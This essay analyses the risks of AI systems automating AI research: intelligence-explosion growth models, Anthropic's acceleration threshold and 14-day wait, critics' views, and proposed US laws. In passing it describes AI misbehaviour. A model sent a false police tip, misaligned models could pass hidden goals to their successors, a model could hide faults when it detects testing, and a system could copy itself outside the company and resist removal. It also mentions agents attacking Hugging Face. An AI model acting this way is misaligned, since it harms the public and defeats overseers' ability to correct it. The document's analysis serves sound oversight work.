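Whether the loop speeds up depends on how quickly new improvements become harder to find. Write *A* for the quality of AI software and *E* for the amount of research effort. Chan and colleagues assume that quality improves at the rate

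d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1 − β) × *E*^λ,

where ^ marks a power. A higher λ means that extra researchers speed up progress more, and a higher β means that improvements get harder to find as the software gets better. If AI does all the research, *E* grows in proportion to *A*, and the percentage growth rate of *A* is proportional to *A*^(λ − β).

The ratio *r* = λ/β is called the returns to research effort. If *r* is above 1, each improvement helps the next one arrive sooner. If it is below 1, progress slows down even though the workforce keeps growing. Estimates from three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9, with average values of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. Each doubling of quality then takes about 76% as long as the one before. Better software alone currently doubles the efficiency of training about every 4.5 months, so nine doublings would take

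4.5 × (1 + 0.76 + 0.76² + … + 0.76⁸) ≈ 17 months.

Progress would then be more than ten times as fast as today. At ten times the speed, AI would advance as much in five weeks as it now does in a year.

These 17 months begin when AI does all of the research, which hasn't happened yet. Chan and colleagues extend recent trends to suggest that by mid-2028, AI systems will complete research projects that last months. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz expects a shorter timeline, writing in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that a naive extrapolation from METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

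### What could stop it

The estimates of *r* are very uncertain. Two of the three 90% ranges extend below 1, one as low as 0.38. If *r* were 0.7, with the same β, each doubling would take about 23% longer than the last, and nine doublings would take about nine years instead of 17 months.

The average λ is also suspiciously high. A λ of 1.40 means that twice as many researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, even though researchers often duplicate one another's work. If twice as many researchers only doubled the speed, and β stayed the same, progress would hardly accelerate at all. Chan and colleagues say the estimates are likely high because computing power grew along with the research workforce, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from bigger computers. But they also note that *r* could be higher because most estimates leave out improvements that developers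 make after a model's main training.

A shortage of computing power could prevent an intelligence explosion. Nobody knows whether useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but if they do, the limited data suggest that better software alone can't cause an explosion. Training runs can also take three months or more, and a model often can't quickly check its answers outside fields such as mathematics and coding.

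Tasks that AI can't do would limit the speed too. If people still do a tenth of the work at their old pace, the whole process can't go more than ten times as fast, even if AI does the rest instantly. Anthropic has met this problem in code review, because Claude writes code faster than people can check it. The bottleneck is worrying because review is also how people catch mistakes, and a company can remove the bottleneck by letting Claude do more of the reviewing. Anthropic tested an automated reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs that led to incidents on the company's website.

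Experts disagree about how likely an intelligence explosion is. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The researchers agreed that AI could improve itself recursively but disagreed about when. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading AI companies were. Even so, 20 of the 25 counted automating AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* explains that some observers compare using AI tools in research to switching from paper to spreadsheets. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in appearing to be close to a breakthrough. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick saw "some marketing" in the company's June report along with "a lot of very sincere beliefs".

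The sceptics have good reasons to distrust the 17-month figure, but less reason to be confident that the loop will die out, because that conclusion depends on the same poor data. The loop could also be dangerous without an explosion. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord includes cases where self-improvement makes progress only a few times faster, and points out that capabilities may still outpace safety research and society's ability to respond.

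### Why the time for correction might run out

Trial and error works only if someone notices a mistake while it is still small. Anthropic took 72 days to discover that its model had sent a false tip to the police. If AI progress were ten times faster, AI would advance as much in those 72 days as it now does in about two years, and the company would be correcting a model that newer ones had long since surpassed.

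Chan and colleagues also warn that as people do less of the research, they lose the opportunity to find problems and the expertise to fix them. AI systems could do the checking, but nobody yet knows how to make them do it reliably.

A misaligned system could also "poison" its successors by passing on its goals. Suppose that each generation has a 2% chance of acquiring a fault that every check misses, and that all later generations inherit it. After nine generations, the chance that the latest model has such a fault is

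1 − 0.98⁹ ≈ 17%.

Anthropic acknowledges that rare misalignment in today's models could grow more frequent and less understood as those models build their successors, "until we lose control of them". It also describes a better possibility, in which the models are aligned enough to solve the remaining problems, or wise enough to stop. A reviewer can't count on this, because the experiment would rely on the quality it is supposed to test.

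Much of this is currently reversible. Staff can delete a bad model and train another from an earlier version. They could not easily do so if the fault was introduced several generations earlier and nobody understood how those models worked. If a system had copied itself to computers outside the company and could resist removal, deleting the original would not help.

### A threshold and a dropped promise

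Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for how much AI is speeding up AI research, meant to give early warning. The company meets the threshold if it observes or expects enough acceleration.

Applying the rule has been difficult. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research, partly because it relied on a small staff survey. The August report stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators.

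In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic declared in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

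This did not stop the research. In its first safety policy, in 2023, Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models' abilities exceeded what its safety measures could handle. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that stopping would not have helped anyone while competitors carried on. In June, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

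A threshold is much less useful if crossing it doesn't require a specific action. It is also a mistake to let the developer alone decide whether an uncertain estimate has reached the threshold, since the developer has a strong interest in the answer.

### What could 14 days reveal?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for slowing AI development. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build its successors. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because studying the models of that time to learn about dangerous ones would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn much more from today's models, he argued, and an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

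This is a sensible way to combine learning by doing with learning by waiting. But in his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei proposed much shorter delays. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. He called this an experiment and said the wait could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The company is also delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks (Parekh, 2026). Amodei proposed that the law require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend substantially.

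Two weeks is long enough to run standard tests and let outside evaluators try the model on difficult tasks. It may also be long enough to catch a fault as obvious as those in July. Staff discovered two of the four incidents compared in the previous case within 14 days of their start. Ninety days would have been enough to find a third, but the fourth took about seven months. Neither period would reliably reveal a fault that the model hides when it detects signs of a test, or one that appears only in its successors.

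In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, estimated how much time the waits would gain. The table gives median delays, which are very uncertain and assume the wait applies throughout the acceleration.

| Wait before using each new model | Delay until AI does all AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all office work |
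|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The gain is small partly because older models continue the research during each wait. Even four weeks is less than a tenth of the extra year that Amodei hoped for in September. Lifland expects the six-week delay in training to gain only two or three days, though he thinks his model somewhat underestimates the gain. He calls the delay from a 14-day wait "non-negligible" and thinks the wait would also be good practice, but he recommends a wait even longer than 60 to 90 days. He also favours limits on the computing power that companies may use for AI research.

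Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, was much harsher. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he supposed that six more generations of Claude would bring the company to the point of no return. Six 14-day waits would then delay the disaster he expects by 84 days. After the first essay, he had compared Amodei's plan to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour, when the driver ought to stop. After the second, he decided that 85 was a fairer figure than 50.

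His calculation counts each wait only as temporary extra time. A wait is worth far more if testers find something and the company responds by cancelling the next step. But the commitment, as Amodei words it, expires after a set number of days, whatever the tests have found. A better rule would also specify results that the model must achieve before it joins the research, and name someone outside the company who could extend the wait. Amodei's proposed agency would have that power. He describes a more limited role for the outside evaluators whom Anthropic is placing inside the company, who verify its practices, report incidents and help assess its models.

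### Would rivals carry on anyway?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he believes companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop building it if the company no longer believed this. Anthropic had argued in June that a pause by one company would only change which company was in front.

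The strength of this argument depends on how much safer the company is than its rivals. Suppose that a careful company would build superintelligence with a 10% chance of disaster and its rival with a 20% chance. If both continue, and the careful company has a 60% chance of finishing first, the overall risk is

0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 20% = 14%.

If the careful company stops and the rival finishes alone, the risk rises to 20%. But stopping might persuade others to agree to a general halt. If such a halt would reduce the risk to 2%, stopping is better when the chance of achieving it is above one in three. If the rival's risk is only 12%, a chance above about one in eight is enough.

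A company only slightly safer than its rivals therefore has a much weaker excuse for continuing. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against dangerous AI, graded seven leading developers in its *AI Safety Index* (July 2025), and none scored above a D for its plans to keep very powerful AI under control. Every company can also believe that it is the careful one. As with the unilateralist's curse, the companies most confident of this are the most likely to go ahead.

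The example also assumes that the careful company doesn't make its rival more reckless by competing. Mowshowitz doubts this in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). Amodei wants Anthropic to lead a "race to the top", in which other companies copy its safety practices. Mowshowitz replies that trying to lead in safety by leading in capabilities encourages the others to race towards superintelligence as well.

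Häggström argues that anyone on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, whatever competitors do. That is right if stopping delays the disaster, but stopping delays nothing if a rival would arrive at the same time with a more dangerous system. Lifland proposes pausing as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States is serious about a deal. If China refused and seemed determined to race, American companies would resume work, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead. Lifland gives more weight to the chance of an agreement than Amodei does, without assuming that one will succeed.

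An agreement to pause would be hard to verify. Anthropic notes that a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and that whoever cheated could take the lead. The parties would also have to settle what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. Arms-control treaties have solved similar problems, but building the necessary inspections and trust took decades.

### The benefits that a delay would postpone

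Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei himself has survived a cancer that would have been untreatable 50 years ago. If he is right, delaying AI would mean that people die of diseases it could have cured.

About 170,000 people die each day, so 15 million would die during a 90-day delay, or 0.19% of the world's population. Even if AI would have saved all of them, the delay would save more expected lives than it lost if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than 0.19 percentage points. For a 14-day delay, the threshold is 0.03 percentage points. These calculations include only people now alive.

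The harm from the wait is probably much lower. Anthropic itself observes that more intelligence "can't learn what a drug does over decades of use". Researchers will still have to test medicines on people, and factories will have to make them, so a 90-day delay in finding a drug may not delay treatment by 90 days. The wait also applies only to research on better AI, so medical researchers can keep using existing models.

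The benefits are therefore a good argument against a long delay in which nobody learns anything, but not against a few months of testing.

### Who has agreed to this?

People who have never used an AI model are also at risk. They can't withdraw from the experiment by avoiding chatbots, and they may not know it is happening. Chan and colleagues point out that companies first use these systems internally, so a company could automate most of its research before outsiders noticed.

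The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute organized in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Hinton and Bengio were among the first of well over 100,000 people to sign it. In a survey of 2,000 American adults that the institute published with the statement, 64% thought that superhuman AI should not be built until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be built. Only 5% favoured fast development without regulation.

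An organization that wanted a ban paid for this survey, which covered one country. It is still much better evidence of what the public wants than a company's belief that people will be grateful later. The statement also puts the burden of proof on those who want to proceed, as the critics of mirror life do.

An open letter on pacing AI development has been signed by 1,386 employees of AI companies. They know more about the experiment than the public does, and criticizing an employer's plans can be risky. But they can't consent for anyone else. They also have less power than the scientists who called for a pause in recombinant DNA research in 1974, several of whom could stop their own experiments.

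Amodei agrees that society must have a say, and lists time for public debate among the reasons to slow down. Two weeks is too short for that debate, and it gives the public a say only if it can change the decision. A law would be the clearest way to ensure that it can.

### What the proposed laws would require

As of 4 December 2026, members of the US Congress had made three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, and none had become law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones.

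Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. That requirement alone would not address much of the danger from self-improvement, because a company can use an unreleased model to build its successor. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, is better suited to this problem. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to watch the research itself, and would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable for harm from their models' unintended actions against third parties. Liability would be useful after an incident like the one at Hugging Face, but no company could pay for a global catastrophe.

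Amodei's outline would also require companies to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would let the government block either step. Agencies, or organizations licensed by those agencies, would test the models. The outline is stricter than a bill that Anthropic had circulated privately in Congress. Under that bill, which The Next Web described in October, evaluators needed no licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophe was imminent.

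Chan and colleagues would first get governments more information about AI research inside companies. Existing laws either don't adequately cover this research or don't specify what to report, so governments lack the data to estimate *r* or to notice an explosion as it begins. They also suggest testing some systems on networks with no outside connection, and preparing ways to pause particular research projects in data centres. They warn that a badly designed power to slow research could let a government hold back every company except a favourite. Published criteria for extending a wait, with a right of appeal, would reduce that danger.

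Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed the draft this month, they would begin around June 2028, about when Chan and colleagues extrapolate that AI will complete research projects that take people months. But in September, Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet. A new law could come too late to prevent that unless its waiting periods and powers to block internal use took effect immediately.
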